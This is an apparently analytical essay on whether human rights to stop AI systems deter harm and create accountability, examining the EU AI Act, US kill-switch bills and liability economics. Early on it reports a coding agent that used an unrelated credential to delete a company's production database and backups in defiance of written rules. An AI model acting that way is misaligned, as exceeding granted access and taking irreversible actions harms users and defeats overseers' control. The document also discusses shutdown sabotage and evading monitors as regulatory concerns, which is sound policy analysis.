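# Human oversight rights over AI as a source of deterrence and accountability

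## What use is a right to intervene if no one can react in time?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor AI systems in use and correct or stop them when something goes wrong. Lawmakers rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for the systems it classes as high-risk. Such rules give someone an *intervention right*, a legal or documented power to override, interrupt or stop a running system, which most people picture as a stop button.

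Three parties recur in these rules. The *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses that system in its own work. The *overseer* is a natural person (a human being, not a company) whose job is to monitor the system and step in. When a hospital buys a program that looks for bleeding in head scans, the software firm is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the radiologist who checks the program's findings is the overseer.

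Unlike the radiologist, the overseer of an AI agent often has no time to look twice. An agent pursues a goal by acting, for example by running commands on a computer, and it can take many actions in a row without anyone approving each one.

### A database gone in nine seconds

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their reservations. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the cloud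 host that held the data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete databases. Railway kept the backups in the same place as the data, so they were deleted too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same command and concedes that the interface ran such deletions immediately, with no undo. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Railway needed two days to recover the data, and PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup in the meantime.

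Crane ran the company, so he had the right to stop the agent, and the project's written rules already forbade destructive commands. More legal power would not have helped him.

### When the brake fails

A person's reaction time, *R*, is the time they take to detect the problem and decide what to do, plus the time the halt takes to work. *T* is the time from the first sign they could have noticed until the harm is complete. If *R* is as long as *T* or longer, intervening prevents none of the harm. If *R* is shorter, intervening prevents the harm that has not yet happened, which is 1 − *R*/*T* of the total if damage builds up at a steady rate.

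Suppose an alert takes 20 seconds to catch the overseer's attention, reading it and deciding takes another 30, and cutting off the agent's access takes 10. These are guesses, and optimistic ones for anyone who has other work to do. *R* is then 60 seconds, so in Crane's nine-second case the halt comes 51 seconds late. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation of a slower case, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a developer's files at that pace. The same overseer would lose about 28,000 files and save about 20,000. An overseer who noticed only half the alerts would save about 10,000 on average.

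How much time a person has to intervene depends on when the count starts. In the PocketOS case, the agent's search for a token was a warning, and someone who recognized it would have had more than nine seconds to react. But they would have had to be watching at that moment and to know that the file had nothing to do with the task.

A right to intervene can still be useful if *T* is lengthened or machines shorten *R*. Deletions through Railway's dashboard already came with a 48-hour grace period, and after the incident Railway (2026) extended it to the interface that the agent had used. Even Crane's ten minutes would have fallen well within that period. To shorten *R*, an adviser writing on Mondaq, a site for professional commentary, recommends software that monitors the agents and reports to people. The adviser used to recommend a human in the loop and a kill switch, but now regards that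 as impossible "in the very scenarios that need it most", because the most advanced agents act faster than a person can follow. Monitoring software may well work better, but if it also halts the agents, no person is exercising a right.

The agent can also wait for permission, which makes *T* as long as anyone likes but can make the agent less useful. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She loses most of the benefit of having the agent if she approves every reply and meeting, but if she looks only at weekly patterns, she learns of a leaked manuscript after it has leaked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats approving each action as impossible once chains of action grow long. It recommends human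 decisions at defined points, with closer control over actions that are sensitive or hard to reverse.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, describes how to handle decisions that cannot wait, such as isolating a computer while an intruder is copying data from it. An accountable person defines beforehand which actions the machine may take immediately. Each action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and an audit follows. Any other action waits for approval or is unavailable to the machine. A person therefore still makes the decision, but does so days or months before the event, and may later have to answer for it.

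### Two functions of one right

The *braking function* of an intervention right is to stop a particular harm while it is happening. Defenders of the right increasingly point to its *accountability function*, the effect it has through the people, records, authority and liability that must exist for anyone to exercise it. Only the braking function depends on someone being able to react in time. A firm that has had to work out who may stop its agent, and what that person would need to see, may already have built a safer agent, even if nobody ever stops it.

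The most useful definition of accountability here comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who wrote in 2007 that an actor is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to a forum that can pass judgment and impose consequences. After the PocketOS incident, Railway published an account of what went wrong, and Crane published a longer and angrier one. People on X passed judgment, some against Railway or Cursor and some against PocketOS for letting an agent near live data, but they could not impose a penalty. Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel, and a court would be a forum in Bovens's full sense.

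Four arrangements are supposed to provide accountability. A *designated responsible person* is a named individual who must answer for a system or a safeguard, whether or not they operate it. *Logs* are automatic records of what the system did and who acted on it. *Documented authority* is a written statement of who may stop the system, on what grounds and without whose permission. *Liability attachment* is the legal link by which a breach of duty or a harm leads to a fine, damages or prosecution for a particular party.

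A right to intervene is less closely tied to a responsible person, logs and liability than the defence suggests. The right does require a person with the authority to use it, although that person need not be the one who must answer for the system. Logs are less closely tied to the right, because nobody needs a log to press a button, but without one it is hard to establish afterwards whether anyone could have pressed it in time. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) holds that records cannot support an assessment of liability unless they show who controlled a given step, what evidence that person had and when intervention was possible. Liability has the weakest tie, since a statute can grant a right to stop a machine without imposing any penalty.

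### The defence in five premises

Put together, the defence runs as follows.

1. Harm at machine speed, meaning harm that is complete before a person can notice, decide and intervene, defeats the braking function in many of the cases that matter most.
2. An intervention right obliges firms to name responsible people, keep logs and document who has authority to stop a system, and the law attaches liability to failures in these arrangements.
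3. That liability reaches the parties that can change the system or its permissions, and does not stop at the overseer.
4. Firms that expect to answer for harm in this way take more care before it happens. They narrow permissions, add delays and undo periods, or hold a system back.
5. Firms would not take as much care under the same duties without the right to intervene.

Therefore an intervention right is worth having even where nobody can react in time.

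This argument is needed because machines can act too fast for people to intervene. It relies mainly on its claims about firms and liability. The last premise is easy to overlook, but without it the argument supports only requirements to name responsible people and keep records, backed by penalties. A legislature could impose these directly without giving anyone the power to stop the machine.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) supports the claim about speed, warning that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) supports the obligation to name people, arguing that oversight requires an organisation to designate individuals, train them and give them a place in its structure. It calls oversight a pillar of "safety and accountability infrastructure", but judges its effectiveness only by whether harm becomes less likely or less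 severe. The accountability function would therefore count towards effectiveness only if it eventually reduced harm, which seems the right test for the claim that firms take more care.

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study of oversight and fairness under the AI Act, states the deterrence idea most plainly. An AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, but oversight puts a natural person in charge who can be. Liability can then serve its two traditional purposes, compensating the victim and deterring future wrongs. The paper also notes that the Act does not itself set up a liability regime. In the paper's account the overseer is liable, but the defence needs liability to fall on someone who can change the system. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit will read scans more carefully, but she cannot redesign the program.

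### What the human is there to do

Part of the confusion comes from asking one person to do many jobs. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a regulator might have in mind when requiring a human in an automated decision, and stress that one person often fills several at once. The right-hand column below, which is not part of their list, applies the timing condition to each role.

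| Role | What the human is there for | Does it depend on reacting in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, bias and bad fits to individual cases | Yes |
| Resilience | Taking over or shutting down in an emergency | Yes |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for a decision | No |
| Dignitary | Showing respect to the people a decision affects | Mostly no |
| Accountability | Being someone who can bear liability or censure | Disputed |
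| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | No; the delay itself adds time |
| Warm body | Keeping a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Linking the system to its users | Mostly no |

Having time to intervene doesn't guarantee that people will correct errors, either. Crootof and colleagues cite a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of those involving a human reviewer.

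The stand-in role is a problem for the defence. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill it, serving as evidence of work whether or not any was done. A firm can name a responsible person, keep logs and write an authority document just to make it look as if oversight is happening. Crootof and colleagues also relay a worse possibility from the scholar Ben Green, that requiring human oversight lends legitimacy to faulty government algorithms without fixing them. If he is right, such requirements can reduce accountability.

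The accountability row is disputed because the overseer's lack of time, which makes the defence necessary, also makes it unfair to hold the overseer responsible. Crootof and colleagues say that a human may legitimately be responsible if he or she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. An overseer who can't keep up with the machine lacks the time, but may still take the blame as a "liability sponge", or as what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, an operator who is blamed for a system he or she barely controlled.

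Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three are together enough for moral responsibility, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A conscientious overseer who is too slow to intervene has the right intentions but is not effective, so on their account she is not morally responsible. They set accountability and liability aside as other possible aims of oversight, and the law can fine people who are not morally responsible. Still, their account is a problem for anyone who says that an overseer who could not have stopped the system is at least accountable.

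Baum and colleagues propose a way out, which is to hold someone else answerable for something done earlier. The person who sets an agent to work, the "principal", must set rules, limits and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect the record afterwards and revise. If harm follows, she must answer for it regardless of fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. The provider has a separate duty to supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has a separate duty to assign a competent overseer. If nobody can make a system overseeable, its use must be postponed. On this view, the weeks or months in which someone could have limited the token or delayed the deletion matter far more in the PocketOS case than the nine seconds.

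Baum and colleagues come closest to the whole defence, though none of these authors puts all five premises together. The answerability they describe is moral, and a firm can owe people an explanation without paying a fine. Their argument also doesn't rest on a right to halt. They treat live intervention as a complement, for use when a condition fixed in advance calls for it, and the principal's duties would be much the same if she had no stop button. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, reach a similar position from the legal side. They want duties to follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior review, with responsibility allocated explicitly beforehand. They consider a merely theoretical capacity to intervene insufficient. They would keep most of what the defence attributes to a right to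 intervene, but attach it to the act of delegation instead.

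## What do the rules require besides a stop button?

The second premise of the defence is the legal claim that a right to intervene brings named people, logs, written authority and liability with it. The EU's AI Act is the obvious place to check this, since it provides for both a stop button and a long list of duties around it. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of those duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of the oversight duties.

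Those duties apply only to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists products that EU safety law already covers, including lifts, toys and medical devices. The hospital's bleeding detector is probably high-risk as a medical device, while a coding agent at a car rental software firm probably isn't high-risk.

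### Who must provide the button, and who must press it

Article 14, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button "or a similar procedure".

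This requirement is weaker than it sounds. The provider must provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit for halting the system. The provider can build the safeguards into the system, or it can leave much of the work to the deployer by describing the necessary measures in the instructions for use.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

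That last duty is an obligation to stop, which is stronger than a right to stop, and nobody has to react quickly to comply with it. A firm that suspends a system the day after it causes harm still prevents the harm it would have caused later. Article 20 similarly requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaches the Act.

Article 26 requires the overseer to have authority, but it doesn't require the deployer to put that authority in writing. The closest requirement is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which must describe the deployer's human oversight measures and the internal governance that will apply if a risk materialises. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit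 scoring or for life and health insurance must carry out this assessment.

### Logs, managers and incident reports

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and let the provider and deployer monitor the system. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

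For most systems, Article 12 does not require the log to show who intervened. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two competent people must normally confirm such a match before the deployer acts on it, and the log must identify them.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, and the Commission's AI Office has five years to act against an infringement by the firms it supervises. If a hiring system rejects qualified applicants, the pattern may emerge only after the logs are gone. The AI Office can order a firm to retain data, but only once it has some reason to investigate.

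Article 17 sets out the main duty inside the provider. It requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures covering design, testing, data, risk and incident reporting. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out "the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for each of these matters. This comes closest to a designated responsible person on the provider's side, but the framework doesn't have to name anyone, and a chart of job titles would seem to satisfy the requirement. Article 17 also doesn't list the decision to shut a system down among the matters for which someone must be responsible.

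Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system after it reaches the market, collecting and reviewing experience from its use to see whether it needs correcting. Gaube and colleagues would call this systemic oversight, which they distinguish from real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Systemic overseers work on aggregate data over days or weeks and, unlike the person operating the stop button, can retrain or redesign the system.

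Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

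*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's reporting threshold as vague about when an incident is serious. This matters because the whole procedure depends on that judgment, and the provider makes it first.

In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission writes that reporting "establishes clear accountability for providers", and to some extent for users. By contrast, the stated aim of Article 14, which contains the stop button requirement, is to prevent or minimise risks.

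### What a breach costs

*Article 99* sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that breach Article 16 and deployers that breach Article 26. Article 16 includes the design requirements, the quality system and the keeping of logs. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, according to DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*, so a provider with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Giving authorities false or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover.

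| Duty | Who bears it | Evidence it leaves | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12: system can record events | Provider | Log entries | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 14: design for oversight, with a stop procedure | Provider | Technical documentation, instructions for use | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 17: quality system and accountability framework | Provider | Written policies, kept for ten years | €15 million or 3% |
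| Article 19: keep logs | Provider, for logs it controls | At least six months of logs | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 26: assign overseers, monitor, suspend use, keep logs | Deployer | At least six months of logs; no written appointment required | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 72: monitor after sale | Provider | Data and reviews from use | €15 million or 3%, by way of Article 17 |
| Article 73: report serious incidents | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | A dated report, then an investigation | National rules, or €15 million or 3% where the AI Office supervises |

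Article 73 is the exception because the list in Article 99 omits it. A provider with no reporting procedure breaches Article 17, but one that has an adequate procedure and ignores it may not. Member states set the penalty for ignoring it, and their rules must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*.

The July amendments partly close this gap. They give the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a firm builds on its own general-purpose model, and allow it to fine those firms for breaching any applicable provision, listed or not. It can also impose periodic payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a firm resists an investigation or ignores a decision. A large laboratory selling a high-risk product built on its own model could face an EU fine for an unreported incident, while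 any penalty for a start-up renting the same model would depend on national law.

All these fines apply to "operators", which include providers, deployers, importers and other firms in the supply chain. An employee who acts as overseer is not an operator, so the Act does not fine the radiologist. Other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive, govern compensation for victims.

### The overseer works for the deployer

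The Act requires the deployer to appoint a person to oversee the AI system. A hospital, for example, appoints a radiologist, while the firm that provides the software need not have an overseer of its own. The radiologist learns about the system from the instructions for use, and the hospital must inform the provider of risks and incidents.

This is awkward for the defence because the radiologist cannot change the program. Her hospital can at least decide where to use it and when to stop.

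Article 25 can move the duties further from the original developer. If a company puts a general-purpose system that is not high-risk to a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, that company becomes the system's provider. The original supplier is no longer the provider of that system, but it must normally cooperate and hand over technical documentation. A supplier of a general-purpose agent can avoid this obligation by clearly stating in its terms that customers may not turn the agent into a high-risk system. The new provider must still build a stop procedure into a system it may not be able to inspect.

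Corporate customers now carry the legal risk themselves, so they could still press suppliers for better controls. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The effect will depend on bargaining power, and a small firm buying from a large laboratory has little.

### No enforcement record yet

The duties in Articles 12 to 27 apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. No authority has therefore enforced Article 14 yet, so any claim that it deters providers is a prediction. Firms may prepare early, but it is hard to tell this apart from what they would have done anyway.

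Even after those dates, the Act will not cover many systems. A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A provider that launches a system in November 2027 and keeps its design largely unchanged could stay outside Article 14 for years. This gives firms a modest reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, including ones that would improve oversight.

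Article 73's reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet, so on a plain reading the duty currently binds no one.

Member states must report to the Commission each year the fines they have issued, according to *Article 99 Penalties*, so data on fines will come eventually. The Commission must also review the state of penalties by 2 August 2028, but that is only eight months after the first high-risk duties begin, which is probably too soon to learn much.

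### What would "effective" oversight take?

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but doesn't define the word. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, analyses the term in a chapter published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the Act's requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment.

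Under the articles, different parties are responsible for different markers. Only the deployer can grant authority. Comprehension depends heavily on the provider's design and instructions. The deployer also controls the working environment, but the Act contains almost nothing about it beyond "necessary support". An overseer can therefore fail because of a gap between what the provider and the deployer do, even when each has done roughly what its own article requires.

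In a podcast on the same research, Fink describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. She calls this setting the human up for failure. She thinks people are poor at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs and better at giving those affected a hearing. She concludes that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and match what people can do, and that having a human in the loop is no reason to relax other safeguards. These points count against the defence mainly where the overseer herself is supposed to provide the accountability.

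Someone will also have to test whether firms comply, and there is a dispute about how. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been trained and knows about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or the auditor can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they notice errors, intervene when they should and override the right outputs.

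Checklists are cheap, but a firm can pass one even if its oversight doesn't work. Experiments show whether it works, but they need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled whether to repeat them after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm could justify whatever it had done as the best possible. European and international bodies were still drafting standards when Langer and colleagues wrote.

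A checklist can show fairly well whether a firm has logs or an accountability framework, but not whether anyone could have stopped the system in time. An auditor could test that with a timed drill, triggering a fault and measuring how long the halt takes. The drill would cost far less than a study of automation bias, and a court could later compare the measured time with how quickly the harm occurred. If regulators check only that a stop button exists, a firm could be certified for oversight even if the button does not work.

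### Rules for the companies that build the models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine model providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. These powers are already in force, unlike those for enforcing Article 14, but they don't give an overseer a stop button.

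An EU code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how model providers can meet their obligations. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission must take commitments under such codes into account when it sets a fine. California, New York and China have their own rules, which differ on whether a firm must name anyone.

| Rule | What it requires about responsibility | Must a firm name an individual? |
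|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Clear allocation of responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk, up to board level | No, it works with roles and committees |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that includes internal governance practices | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework on similar lines | Apparently not in the final version |
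| China's algorithm rules | Registration of certain algorithms with the internet regulator | Yes, a person responsible for algorithm security |

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models, with the heaviest duties on those earning more than $500 million a year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting period of 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

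The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments rewrote it on California's model and seem to have removed that requirement.

China's rules are the only ones of the four that clearly attach a person's name to the duty. The country's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require services able to shape public opinion to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the registration names the person responsible for algorithm security. Providers of generative AI services that can shape public opinion must register too. Fines under the 2022 rules are small, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, so any deterrence would have to come mainly from the named person's exposure or from the regulator's power to suspend a service. None of the four gives the people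 responsible, named or not, a right to stop a model.

The American state laws may not remain in their present form. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws.

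### The AI Kill Switch Act

A second bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), does concern stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to make rules requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

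A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Covered incidents are sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario" in which the system pursues a goal nobody intended. The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing, which matters for some of the incidents of 2026.

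After such an incident the department could order a proportionate response, from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, points out that the company would have to carry out the order itself, so the government would not get its own switch. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime.

Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaching the general duties and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. When setting a penalty, the department would have to consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, which gives companies a reason to come forward. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

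The bill requires less preservation of evidence than the press coverage implies. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes mandatory incident reporting and the preservation of forensic records. But the bill requires companies to preserve a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and telemetry (operational data) only once the department issues an emergency order. It doesn't require them to keep logs before then, and since a report may take 15 days, much of the evidence could be lost in the meantime. The bill also doesn't require a named individual.

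The AI Act gives the stop button to an employee of the deployer, while this bill would require the provider to keep the means of stopping the AI and make it accountable for using them. That is much closer to what the defence needs. But the duty to stop would come from the government's order, and the bill gives neither customers nor anyone inside the company a right to intervene.

The bill isn't law. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

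## How could these duties change a provider's conduct before any harm?

No authority has enforced Article 14 yet, so the claim that oversight duties make providers more careful rests on theory. That theory comes from the economics of crime and accidents and is much older than the AI Act.

### The expected cost of an offence

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money elsewhere. Suppose the offence earns him *Y* and carries a fine *f*, and *p* is the probability of conviction, which requires someone to detect the breach and attribute it to him. His expected income is then *Y* − *pf*, where *pf* is the *expected sanction*. A firm that saves €1 million by skipping a required test, and faces a 10 percent chance of a €5 million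 fine, comes out €500,000 ahead on average.

A legislature can raise either the penalty or the probability of conviction. Bigger fines cost the state almost nothing, while a higher probability of conviction takes inspectors and courts. Catching only a few offenders and fining them heavily therefore saves money, but it fails when they cannot pay. The two approaches are also interchangeable only for someone indifferent to risk. In Becker's model, people who like risk respond more to a higher probability, and people who dislike it respond more to a bigger penalty. He cites early estimates for seven felonies, from murder to car theft, in which the probability usually mattered more. These estimates don't cover software firms, but they give some reason to care about duties such as logging, which raise the probability of conviction without changing the penalty.

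The law can respond to the risk of accidents by waiting for harm and making the injurer pay, or by prescribing precautions in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that bear on the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might never face a suit, and what each method costs to run. An AI provider usually knows its system better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a small provider may be unable to pay for a large harm, and victims may never find out whose system caused it, which favours regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. Oversight duties fit that conclusion fairly well, since they prescribe some precautions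 and also produce evidence that a later claim for damages would need.

### The provider's calculation

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models an injurer who spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident with losses *l*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*l*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. At that level, the last euro spent on care reduces the expected loss by one euro.

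A provider deciding on a single safeguard faces a simpler version. It will invest if

cost of the safeguard < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm × share of that harm it expects to pay.

The share of a harm that a provider expects to bear is the expected sanction divided by the harm. If the share is 100 percent, the provider does what is best for society. It is usually lower, and people who defend intervention rights are in effect claiming that the duties around those rights raise it.

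In a hypothetical example, a safeguard that delays irreversible actions and has staff review them costs €2 million a year. It cuts the yearly chance of a €100 million harm from 10 percent to 4 percent. This reduces expected harm by €6 million a year, so society should want the provider to buy the safeguard.

If the provider expects to pay for only a quarter of such harms, because victims often cannot show whose system was at fault, the safeguard saves it €1.5 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the provider does not invest. If logs and named persons raise the share to 60 percent, the saving rises to €3.6 million and the provider invests. If it can then shift half of that liability to the overseer or the deployer, the saving falls to €1.8 million and it does not invest.

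In this example, the chance of harm depends on whether the provider buys the safeguard beforehand, not on a human intervening. The safeguard is worth buying only if the provider would pay for at least one third of harms. A provider that would otherwise pay for 60 percent can therefore shift up to 44 percent of its liability and still have reason to buy it.

Much depends on who receives the shifted half of the liability. A deployer that now bears it would also save €1.8 million a year from the safeguard, so it could offer the provider €500,000 to install it, and both would gain. An individual overseer cannot make that offer, so liability shifted to her mostly stops being an incentive to improve the system.

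The provider's incentive also depends on the liability rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which the provider pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If courts regard the safeguard as adequate care, buying it removes the provider's whole liability. At a 25 percent share, that saves €2.5 million a year instead of €1.5 million under strict liability, so the provider invests even with poor records. Shavell describes the incentive under negligence as sharper for this reason. But victims bear the remaining €4 million of expected harm each year, so a provider may launch a system that does more harm than it is worth. Courts must also know which safeguards count as adequate care, and the loose wording of Article 14 offers little guidance.

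### Three ways the duties could matter

A provider has to pay in advance for the ability to stop a system, even if no one ever uses it. Engineers have to work out which actions they can interrupt, which permissions to cut, and what state this will leave the system in. Some of this work makes other safeguards cheaper. If €1.2 million of the €2 million in the example goes on access controls that a stop function needs anyway, the remaining €0.8 million is worth spending even for a provider that pays for only a quarter of harms, provided there is no protection until both parts are in place. This channel depends least on lawsuits, since a regulator can inspect the system before anything goes wrong. But if inspectors check only that a stop button exists, this is also where providers can comply most cheaply.

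Records affect how liability is divided. An AI agent's harmful act may involve the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, the customer that set the permissions, and the overseer. Without a record, each can blame the others. A good log makes it more likely that the right party pays, and that party is not always the provider. If the log shows that a customer switched off the delay on deletions, the provider's share of the liability rightly falls and the customer's rises, since the customer made that choice.

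Personal exposure influences the people who make a provider's decisions. The formula treats the provider as a single decision-maker, but a manager may receive a bonus for launching on time and have left the company by the time a court awards damages. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, a study of how the law should hold companies liable for their employees' wrongs, note that managers of publicly held firms bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but do not directly bear the firm's liability for it. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, regards managers as prime targets for legal incentives because of their leverage over employees, and thinks civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on them.

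Fining managers doesn't easily solve this. Suppose the safeguard in the example would delay a launch and cost the responsible manager a €100,000 bonus. If the safeguard lowers the chance of harm by 6 percentage points, and there is a 60 percent chance that someone traces the harm to her, the fine would have to reach about €2.8 million before a risk-neutral manager gained by buying the safeguard. Few managers could pay that. Arlen and Kraakman add that for accidental harms the firm ends up covering employees' expected liability anyway, through higher wages or reimbursement, so a personal fine becomes another cost to the company.

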